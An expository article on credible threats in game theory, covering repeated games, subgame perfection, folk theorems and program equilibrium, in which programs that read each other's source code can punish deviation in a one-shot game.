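# Punishment threats written in source code: why they need no later incentive, and what happens when the code cannot be trusted

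## What makes a threat credible in a repeated game?

In game theory, a threat is one player's announcement that it will respond to another player's move by hurting that player. The threat is credible if the threatener would choose to carry it out if the occasion arose. This condition matters because punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A firm that sells below cost to ruin a new competitor loses money on its own sales, and a state that closes its border to a neighbour's goods also loses the trade. A threat does not deter a player who can work out that the threatener would back down.

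In the standard account, a threat can be credible even when carrying it out hurts the punisher, because the players will meet again and the punisher can recover the loss later. In a newer branch of the theory, players submit computer programs that read each other's source code, and a threat can work even in a game played only once. This section explains the standard account with two small games.

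### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers already include everything the players care about. Someone who would feel bad about defecting would have different numbers.

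If the other player cooperates, defecting gives 3 and cooperating gives 2. If the other player defects, defecting gives 0 and cooperating gives -1. Defection is better either way, so both players defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes it as a situation in which each player is satisfied with their choice after the fact. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to defection.

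Threats are useless in a game that is played once with simultaneous moves. A player might say "if you defect, I will defect too", but by the time anyone sees a defection, the game is over.

### The entry game

In the second game, one firm can respond to the other's move. A firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each firm -1. The payoffs come from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes.

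The incumbent would like to keep its 2, so it announces that it will fight anyone who enters. The usual way to check whether the entrant should believe this is backward induction, which starts by working out what the player making the last decision would choose, then steps back to the decision before it and treats the later choice as known. Here the incumbent decides last. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets -1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so it accommodates, and its threat is empty. The entrant foresees this and enters, because it gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out.

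A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that would not be carried out. Take the pair of plans "stay out" and "fight if the entrant enters". The entrant cannot gain by switching, because entering against a fighter gives it -1. The incumbent cannot gain either, because nobody enters, so changing its planned response to entry leaves its payoff at 2. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the incumbent would drop its threat if the entrant entered. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, notes that game theorists call such equilibria imperfect.

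In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not carry out. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at some decision point and contains everything that can follow from it. If players move simultaneously, it must start at a point where all of them know what has happened so far. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are mutual best responses in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the entry game, one subgame begins just after entry. Only the incumbent moves there, and fighting is not its best move, so "enter, accommodate" is subgame perfect and "stay out, or I fight" is not.

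Subgame perfection assumes that the incumbent can choose freely once the entrant is in, whatever the incumbent announced beforehand. This is true in the entry game as described.

### How repetition pays for punishment

In a repeated game, players play the same base game (textbooks usually say "stage game") repeatedly, and each sees what happened in earlier periods. The central idea, as Wolitzky (2024) describes it in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, is that players can use this information to condition what they do now on past play, and so reward or punish each other for it.

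To compare a loss now with gains later, we use the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff next period. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. The discount factor can represent a player's patience or the probability that there will be a next period. A payoff of x in every period forever, starting now, is worth x/(1 - δ) today.

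A strategy in a repeated game must specify an action for every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only twice, a strategy consists of five choices: one for the first round and one for the second round after each of the four possible first-round outcomes.

The best-known strategy of this kind is the grim trigger. Cooperate at first, and go on cooperating as long as both players have always cooperated. If anyone ever defects, defect from then on without end. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every period, worth 2/(1 - δ). A player who defects gets 3 once and then 0 for ever, worth 3. Cooperation is at least as good when

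2/(1 - δ) ≥ 3, that is, δ ≥ (3 - 2)/(3 - 0) = 1/3.

The threat of punishment deters defection when the discount factor δ is at least the defector's immediate gain divided by the gap between the payoff from defecting and the payoff in each round of punishment. At δ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 4 and defection 3. At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth only 2.5, and the threat is too weak.

The threat is also credible. After a defection, both players' strategies are to defect forever. A player who cooperated instead would get -1 rather than 0 in that period, and nothing later would change, because the other would keep defecting regardless. Neither player therefore wants to depart from the punishment. It is self-enforcing because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the base game, and repeating a base-game equilibrium whatever has happened before is always an equilibrium of the repeated game.

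Tit-for-tat shows that a threat can deter defection without being credible. Under this strategy a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. When both use it and the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, neither gains by defecting first, so it is a Nash equilibrium. But if one player does defect, tit-for-tat has the victim defect while the offender cooperates, and then they swap roles each period, so the victim's payoffs run 3, -1, 3, -1 and so on. If the victim forgave the defection instead, both would cooperate from then on and the victim would get 2 every period. At δ = 0.9 retaliating is worth about 11 and forgiving is worth 20, so the victim would rather not punish. Yildiz, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, shows that tit-for-tat is subgame perfect at just one value of δ, which for the payoffs used here is 1/3, where the victim is indifferent between retaliating and forgiving.

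Threatening to fall back on a base-game equilibrium works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. The idea goes back to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). If some Nash equilibrium of the base game is worse for every player than a given outcome, players who are patient enough can sustain that outcome by threatening to revert to the equilibrium for good.

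### When punishing costs the punisher

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punisher gives up nothing in the period of punishment, because defecting is the best reply to a defector. In the entry game, fighting gives the incumbent -1 when it could have had 1, so it needs a reason from outside that period to fight.

Suppose the incumbent faces a new entrant in every period, forever, and each entrant knows how the incumbent treated earlier entrants. The strategies that Yildiz analyses for a single, returning entrant also apply here. An entrant enters only if the incumbent has accommodated someone before, and the incumbent accommodates only if it has done so before. Now suppose the incumbent has never accommodated anyone, but an entrant comes in anyway.

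| Incumbent's choice | This period | Every later period | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | -1 | 2 | -1 + 2δ/(1 - δ) |
| Accommodate | 1 | 1 | 1 + δ/(1 - δ) |

Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in every later period. With discount factor δ, the incumbent gains from fighting when δ/(1 - δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.8 the later gains are worth 4, more than the immediate loss. At δ = 0.5 they are worth only 1, so the incumbent gives in, and any entrant who can work this out enters.

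The other equilibrium conditions also hold. If the incumbent has never accommodated, an entrant stays out, because entering would give it -1 rather than 0. Once the incumbent has accommodated, everyone expects it to do so again, and fighting would lower its payoff by 2 without changing that expectation. By fighting, the incumbent protects its record of never accommodating, which is worth 1 per period and cannot be regained once lost.

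The thresholds 1/3 and 2/3 apply to the patience of different players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player tempted to defect must care enough about the future for the threat of punishment to deter them. In the entry game, each entrant plays only once, so the threshold applies to the punisher, who must care enough about the future to accept the loss from punishing.

Repetition can make the incumbent's threat credible but does not guarantee it. At any discount factor, it is still a subgame perfect equilibrium for every entrant to enter and for the incumbent always to accommodate. The threat holds if entrants expect the incumbent to carry it out, and if the incumbent expects that accommodating once would convince later entrants that it will accommodate them too.

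### The known last period

The argument works only if there is always a later period. Selten showed what happens otherwise with a chain-store game, described by Rosenthal. The chain has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, each knowing what has happened so far. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5 in that town. If it enters, both get 2 when the chain responds cooperatively and 0 when it responds aggressively.

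The chain seems to have good reason to fight early entrants. If all 20 competitors stay out, it collects 100, compared with 40 if they all enter and it always cooperates. Even if it had to fight the first two to deter the other 18, it would make 90.

The game can be solved backwards from town 20, where the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it cooperates and competitor 20 enters. In town 19 the chain might want to fight to deter competitor 20, but competitor 20 will enter whatever happens, so the chain cooperates there too and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain never fights. "Always fight" and "never enter" do form a Nash equilibrium, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out, but it is not a perfect equilibrium.

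Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unravels in the same way if the players know which round is the last. More generally, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, if a base game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium and the players repeat it a fixed, finite number of times, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game is to play that equilibrium in every round, whatever happened before.

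The condition that there be only one equilibrium is essential. The same lecture notes give a game that two players play twice. In the first round both can get 4 by restraint, though either could get 5 by departing from it. The second round has one equilibrium that gives each player 3 and another that gives each player 1. If the players agree to play the good equilibrium after restraint and the bad one after anything else, restraint yields 4 + 3 = 7 and departing yields 5 + 1 = 6. The threat is credible even with only one round left, because the bad outcome is also an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the entry game don't offer players this choice of equilibria in the last round.

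Selten's result is known as a paradox because hardly anyone believes that a real chain store would behave that way. Intuition suggests that the threat would keep competitors out at least until the last few towns. Rosenthal's explanation is that players are never certain of each other's later moves. If competitor 20 thinks the chain might fight, the chain loses less by fighting in town 19, so competitor 19 has more reason to worry, and these doubts grow with each step back towards town 1.

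Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson gave another explanation in the early 1980s. If there is a small chance that a player is of a type that likes to punish, an ordinary player has a reason to imitate that type so that the others stay unsure which type they face. This makes the threat credible, but the outcome depends on which kind of irrationality one assumes to be possible. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, by varying the kind, a theorist can obtain any outcome that endless repetition would allow, even while keeping the probability of irrationality as small as one likes.

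### Punishing those who fail to punish

Folk theorems describe which outcomes players can sustain in an endlessly repeated game. They got their name because game theorists knew the original one for years before anybody published it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, since a player facing a defector can always defect. The basic folk theorem is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff. In the proof, if anyone deviates from that outcome, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for ever.

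Threatening punishment gives a Nash equilibrium, but the punishers may not want to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin write that "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish". One old idea is to threaten the punishers as well. If player 2 fails to punish player 1, player 1 punishes player 2. If player 1 fails to do so, player 2 punishes player 1, and so on without end. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved that this works when players do not discount the future.

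Enforcing each punishment with a longer one can fail when players discount the future, as a small game from Fudenberg and Maskin shows. Each player chooses to be mild or harsh. If both are mild, each gets 1. If both are harsh, each gets -1. If only one is harsh, the harsh player gets -2 and the mild player gets 0. A player can therefore hold the other to 0 by being harsh, but suffers more than the victim. To make a player accept -2 for several periods, there must be a longer punishment for refusing, and a still longer one to enforce that. Without discounting, the punishments can lengthen forever. With discounting, the far future counts for almost nothing, so even an endless punishment has limited force, and at some level no punishment is strong enough to enforce the one before it.

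For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both punish each other at once. After any deviation, both play harsh for a set number of periods and then return to the agreed play. If either deviates during the punishment, the count restarts. A player who switches to mild to avoid hurting himself gets at most 0 in that period, because the opponent is still playing harsh, and he delays the return to the agreed play. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from the original deviation, but short enough that enduring it and then returning to the agreed play is better than getting 0 forever. Such a length always exists if the players are patient enough.

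In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same scheme has both players defect for a while and then return to cooperation. One period of punishment is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 1/2, and two periods are enough if δ is at least about 0.37. As the punishment gets longer, the minimum δ falls toward 1/3, the threshold for the grim trigger. Players who are somewhat more patient than the grim trigger requires can therefore sustain cooperation with much milder punishments.

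With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to hold everyone else to their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player, at the same time. In that case, Fudenberg and Maskin reward the punishers. The others punish the deviator for a while, and afterwards each of them gets a small permanent bonus that the deviator does not get. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus. This requires that the players' payoffs can vary separately. In one of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so any reward for the punishers would go to the deviator too. The theorem fails there because the minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

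The incumbent in the repeated entry game already faces a version of this discipline. If it fails to fight, later entrants "punish" it by entering, which is in their own interest because entering against an incumbent that won't fight gives them a payoff of 1.

When players are patient, requiring threats to be credible rules out few payoffs and mainly changes how the players must punish. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which, above a certain discount factor, players can reach exactly the same payoffs in Nash equilibrium as in subgame perfect equilibrium.

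Ismail (2022), in the preliminary draft *Credible equilibrium*, objects that subgame perfection is not a strict enough test, because it allows the grim trigger, which hurts the punisher as well as the offender. After a defection the players face the same endless game as before, yet they get 0 in every period instead of 2. Ismail counts a threat as credible only if carrying it out leaves the threatener no worse off than in the identical game without the punishment, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only constant defection passes this test. The objection has force if the players can agree together to forget the past. Subgame perfection requires only that no player would gain by changing course alone, and a player who goes back to cooperating alone gets -1 instead of 0.

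### A game with no later period

In these equilibria, every player who takes a loss to punish is compensated later, through a return to cooperation, a bonus, or entrants who stay away. A game played only once corresponds to δ = 0, which is below both 1/3 and 2/3. An incumbent who fights a single entrant loses 2 and gets nothing back, and the entrant knows this. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no player can respond to a defection before the payoffs arrive. A threat can work in a one-shot game only if something other than a future gain makes the threatener carry it out.

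## How can a program retaliate in a game that is played only once?

Players can retaliate against defection even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they send computer programs to act for them. Because each program's code exists before the program acts, the programs can read each other's code first, and each can defect in the same round if the other's code would defect.

### The program game

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes two programmers whose programs run on a shared computer. Each program sets whether the public can access its owner's disk space. Both programmers gain if both allow access, but each would do best if only the other allowed it, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

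A program game can be built on any base game. Each owner i chooses a program pᵢ from a set of permitted programs, without seeing the other owner's choice. The computer runs each program with the other's text as input, and p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ outputs when given p₂. The outcome is the pair of actions (p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), and each owner gets the base-game payoff for that pair. A program may also randomise between actions with stated probabilities, in which case each owner's payoff is the average weighted by those probabilities.

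Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program alone. For player 1, this means that for every permitted program q,

u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)) ≤ u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff function. This is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. In the base game, a player who considers switching actions takes the other's action as given. In the program game, player 1 takes the other's program as given, but that program may choose a different action once it reads q. The retaliation is the change from p₂(p₁) to p₂(q).

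The definition requires every program to produce an action. Tennenholtz ensures that every program stops by using a small programming language without loops, and he gives the owner of a faulty program a worse payoff than any the base game offers. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, instead treats a program that never stops as if it had output some default action, such as defection.

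*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that each pure Nash equilibrium of the base game (one in which nobody randomises) survives when programs can read each other's code, because each owner can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays the equilibrium action. Two programs that always defect are therefore a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reading code also adds new equilibria, which are the more interesting ones.

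### The copy-checking program

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs. The first line compares these texts character by character, without checking what either program would do. Programs can do this because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that programs can read, as John von Neumann explained in a 1945 report on an early computer. The pair after DO gives the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, so DO (1,0), the reward clause, means "cooperate for certain". The second line is the punishment clause, and it applies to every text that differs from the program's own, however slightly. The third line ends the run.

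If both owners submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. Suppose player 2 instead submits any other program q. The texts differ, so player 1's program defects. Let x be the probability that q cooperates. Player 2 then gets -1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is -x, which is less than the 2 it would get from the original program. The same holds for player 1, so the two copies are a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

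In the repeated game, a player who abandons the grim trigger gets a payoff of 3 once before punishment begins. A deviator in the one-shot program game never gets that 3, because the copy-checking program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies cooperate too. There is no immediate gain for later punishment to outweigh, so the proof needs no condition on patience.

R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, both before Tennenholtz's paper. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. In both versions the program reproduces its own text to make the comparison, a technique called quining. In 1987 the game theorist Ken Binmore also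 imagined players exchanging codes for their programs before play, but he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Tennenholtz added the equilibrium concept and a result for games in general.

### A punishment for each deviator

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection serves as the punishment whoever deviates. Other games need a different punishment for each player, and sometimes the punishers must randomise. The general program uses the minimax payoff from the folk theorems, also called the minimax value. For player i it is

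vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ),

where each player may randomise, but independently of the rest. The punishers commit to the strategies that achieve the minimum, and player i can do no better than vᵢ against them.

Tennenholtz's general program starts with a table that lists each player's part in an agreed outcome and, for every pair of different players i and j, the strategy that j must play to hold i down to vᵢ. The program then compares the other players' texts with its own, one at a time. If player i's text differs, the program plays its owner's part in the punishment of i and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its owner's part in the agreed outcome. All players submit the same text, and a variable called MY INDEX identifies the player each copy acts for.

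The entry game can illustrate this, if the entrant chooses between entering and staying out while the incumbent chooses how it would respond to entry. The incumbent can hold the entrant to 0 by fighting, since the entrant then does best to stay out. The entrant can hold the incumbent to 1 by entering, since the incumbent then does best to accommodate. Suppose the agreed outcome is that the entrant stays out and the incumbent's response to entry would be to accommodate. Both owners submit this program:

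```
IF MY INDEX = incumbent AND entrant's text ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN fight
IF MY INDEX = entrant AND incumbent's text ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN enter
OTHERWISE entrant stays out, incumbent would accommodate
```

With the agreed programs, the entrant gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant submits another program, the incumbent's program fights any entry, so the entrant gets -1 by entering or 0 by staying out. If the incumbent submits another program, the entrant's program enters, so the incumbent gets at most 1. Neither owner therefore gains by switching programs. In the base game, the agreed pair of plans is not a Nash equilibrium, because an entrant who expects accommodation would enter.

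The general proof follows the same steps. If everyone submits the program, the agreed outcome results. If player i alone submits something else, the other programs detect the difference and together hold i to at most i's minimax value, vᵢ. Player i therefore gains nothing by deviating as long as the agreed outcome gives i at least vᵢ. Tennenholtz concludes that the program equilibria of a game yield exactly the payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player at least their minimax value.

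With two players, neither can be forced below their minimax value. Each can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixture of actions that guarantees this value against any opponent. The opponent's program can read the probabilities, but it can't predict which action will be drawn.

The theorem allows very unequal outcomes. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are 3q - p and 3p - q. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then gets 0.5 and player 2 gets 2.5. Both payoffs are above 0, so a pair of programs can sustain this division in equilibrium too. The theorem shows which outcomes the players can sustain, but not which one they will agree on.

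### What stands in for the future

Tennenholtz describes his program as a way to apply the idea behind the folk theorems for repeated games to a game played once. In both cases, the players agree on an outcome and hold any lone deviator to the minimax value. The payoffs are also nearly the same, and shared randomness closes the remaining gap.

In a repeated game, the punisher sees a past action and punishes in later rounds, so the punishment must outweigh a gain that the deviator already has. In the program game, the punisher's program reads the deviator's source code and punishes before the deviator has gained anything. Source code also reveals more than an action does. If player 2 has agreed to cooperate with probability one half, a single defection does not reveal whether he kept to the agreement, but his program's code shows the probability.

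The difference between repeated games and program games is even greater when punishing hurts the punisher. In Fudenberg and Maskin's game of mild and harsh play, players in the repeated version needed a second layer of incentives to play harsh. In the program game, they need only a line of code that plays harsh if the other program's text differs from its own. That line is already in the submitted program, which runs only once, so there is no later round in which anyone must reward or punish the punisher.

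### Commitment devices

Submitting a program is one way to fix a response in advance. A seller can also advertise that she will match any competitor's price, and a client can hire a lawyer with a known style. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers all of these with a single two-player model. Each player chooses a commitment device from a set, and each device has a response function that specifies its action against every device the opponent might choose. Each player's choice is a best response to the other's, and the chosen devices then determine the actions.

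A device must respond to the other device itself, because responding to its final action can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises.

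The circle disappears if each advertisement refers to what the other advertisement states. Suppose both shops post a price of $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the price in the competitor's advertisement. Both then sell at $450. Neither shop undercuts the other, but each advertisement yields a definite price whatever the competitor prints. The game theorist Nigel Howard (a different Howard from the one who wrote the BASIC program) dealt with the circle in 1971 by building an endless hierarchy, in which rules at each level respond to rules at the level below. Letting devices respond to devices makes the hierarchy unnecessary. Tennenholtz's program also avoids the circle, because it compares the two programs' texts and doesn't need to know what the other program will output.

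Kalai and colleagues also require that commitment be voluntary. For every action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that plays that action, whatever device the opponent chooses. The opponent's devices may detect that the player has not committed, but they must respond the same way to every neutral device. A player can therefore decline to commit and keep the chosen action private. In Tennenholtz's program game, by contrast, an opponent's program can read a program that always cooperates and exploit it.

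Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, or play without one. Lawyers recognise each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer and means to cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, one spouse gets the following:

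| This spouse's choice | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | -1 | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| **No lawyer, is aggressive** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Whatever lawyer the other spouse hires, a flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice, so it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and each gets 2. If one spouse switches to a tough lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer becomes aggressive and the spouse who switched gets 0. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, because neither spouse can get more than 0 against a tough lawyer. The flexible lawyer works like the copy-checking program but applies a looser test, checking for a type of opponent instead of an exact text.

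### Sharing by lottery

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. In some games this leaves out the best outcomes. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. The fairest efficient outcome is for each player to be the sole fighter half the time, which gives both an average of 5. In a repeated game the players could achieve this by taking turns.

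In a single round, independent coin tosses do much worse, because sometimes both players fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability x, each gets 2x² + 10x(1 - x) = 10x - 8x² on average. The maximum is 3 1/8, at x = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for Tennenholtz's programs in a close variant of this game.

They reach 5 by adding a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw that neither player can bias. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and puts it in their device. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. Otherwise, they swap roles. As long as one player draws evenly from the whole range, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, so the other player gains nothing by changing their number.

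Besides the number, each device contains the proposed plan and a fallback action. If the two plans are the same, the lottery decides the actions. If they differ, each device plays its fallback, which its owner has drawn from the minimax strategy against the other player. In this game the fallback is to fight, so a player who proposes a different plan gets at most 2. A player who does not wish to commit submits a special symbol in place of the plan. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every finite two-player game, a single voluntary set of such devices has equilibria that yield every payoff pair the players could reach by coordinating their randomising, provided each gets at least the minimax value.

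Tennenholtz's programs achieve less than these devices, even though the programs can randomise while they run and the devices cannot. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to their letting owners randomise over which device to submit, whereas Tennenholtz considers only equilibria in which each owner submits one program for certain. The lottery also depends on which devices are permitted. A device that could read the opponent's number and fallback and respond freely to them might exploit them, and the construction rules such devices out.

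Under both results, the players still have to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Without talking beforehand, they are unlikely to pick the same contract. Non-binding talk is usually enough to solve this.

### Tests that do not need identical text

The copy-checking program is hard to coordinate on, because the two owners must agree on every character. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that McAfee's and Howard's programs would defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to foresee each of them. Programs in later work therefore test what the opponent's program does, however it is written.

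Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against this program while it cooperates. When two copies meet, each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it, and both cooperate if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The programs' code guarantees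 that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists. The program punishes every opponent whose cooperation it cannot verify, including some that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses a trial run instead of a proof. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The random cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and every level above copies that move. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)y,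 and the opponent gets 3ε + (2 - 3ε)y on average. When ε is less than 2/3, this is highest at y = 1, where it equals 2. A program that always defects gets only 3ε, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, and if 1 - ε stands for the discount factor δ, ε ≤ 2/3 is the same condition as δ ≥ 1/3 in the repeated game. His 2022 note shows that this program and several proof-based ones cooperate with each other if their settings are compatible, but the copy-checking program defects against all of them.

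With three or more players, simple simulation may never finish, because each program must simulate at least two others, which each simulate two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, have each program first draw at random how many levels deep it will go, then run the others with shorter limits, so the chain must end. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain every payoff the players could reach by coordinating their randomising, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimax value. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's result. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A program can defect with probability 3/4 in a way that makes its behaviour the same in every simulated round. The other two programs then detect the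 defection independently, each with probability at most 3/4, and cannot coordinate their punishment. The defector averages at least 10 21/32 pieces, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. Unlike proof, simulation also works on programs nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks.

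## Why does the program's threat not have to serve its owner's later interest?

A program's owner decides only which program to submit, and the computer then runs the code. In a repeated game, a threat is credible only if the punisher would choose to carry it out when the time came. In a program game nobody makes that choice, so the threat doesn't have to meet this condition.

### One decision and no subgame

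In the ordinary entry game, the threat fails because entry starts a subgame in which the incumbent does better by accommodating.

If the two firms submit programs instead, they make all their decisions at the start. The run is then a calculation, and each pair of programs has only one possible result (or one set of probabilities over results, if the programs randomise).

The owners can submit their programs at different times, as long as the second owner hasn't seen the first owner's program. As *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains, game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing what the other chose. In a program game (also called an "open-source game"), the programs receive the information about each other, and only when they run.

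The second owner's decision doesn't begin a subgame, because that owner doesn't know what the first one submitted. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. This includes every program equilibrium, since Tennenholtz's program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

The equilibrium conditions show where the cost of punishing has gone. Let p₁ be the entrant's program and p₂ the incumbent's. The condition for player 1 in the definition of program equilibrium applies to the entrant. The matching condition for the incumbent is

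u₂(p₁(q₂), q₂(p₁)) ≤ u₂(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) for every other incumbent program q₂.

Suppose the entrant submits a program q₁ that enters, and p₂ fights it. The incumbent gets u₂(q₁(p₂), p₂(q₁)) = -1, but this payoff appears in neither condition. The entrant's condition covers only what the price war does to the entrant, and the incumbent's condition covers only what the incumbent could gain against p₁, the entrant's equilibrium program, which stays out.

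The equilibrium would survive even if the incumbent lost 100 in a price war instead of 1. In the repeated entry game, however, the incumbent would then have to give up 101 now to protect 1 in every later period, so it would fight only if its discount factor were at least 101/102, or about 0.99, instead of 2/3.

Slantchev (2014) sets out to disprove the common view that a threat is believable only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side that made it. He also lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A submitted program reduces its owner's freedom of action, whereas repeated games change future payoffs.

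### Which clause needs binding?

A program binds its owner to everything in it, but not every clause needs to be binding. Suppose the owner could see the result of reading the other side's code and then choose his own action, with the other side's action fixed. If he would choose what the program does, that clause doesn't need to be binding.

| Game and clause | The program's action | The free owner's choice | Needs binding? |
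|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, punishment clause | Defect | Defect (0 rather than -1, or 3 rather than 2) | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, reward clause | Cooperate | Defect (3 rather than 2) | Yes |
| Entry game, incumbent's punishment clause | Fight | Accommodate (1 rather than -1) | Yes |
| Entry game, incumbent's reward clause | Nothing to do, since the entrant stays out | The same | No |

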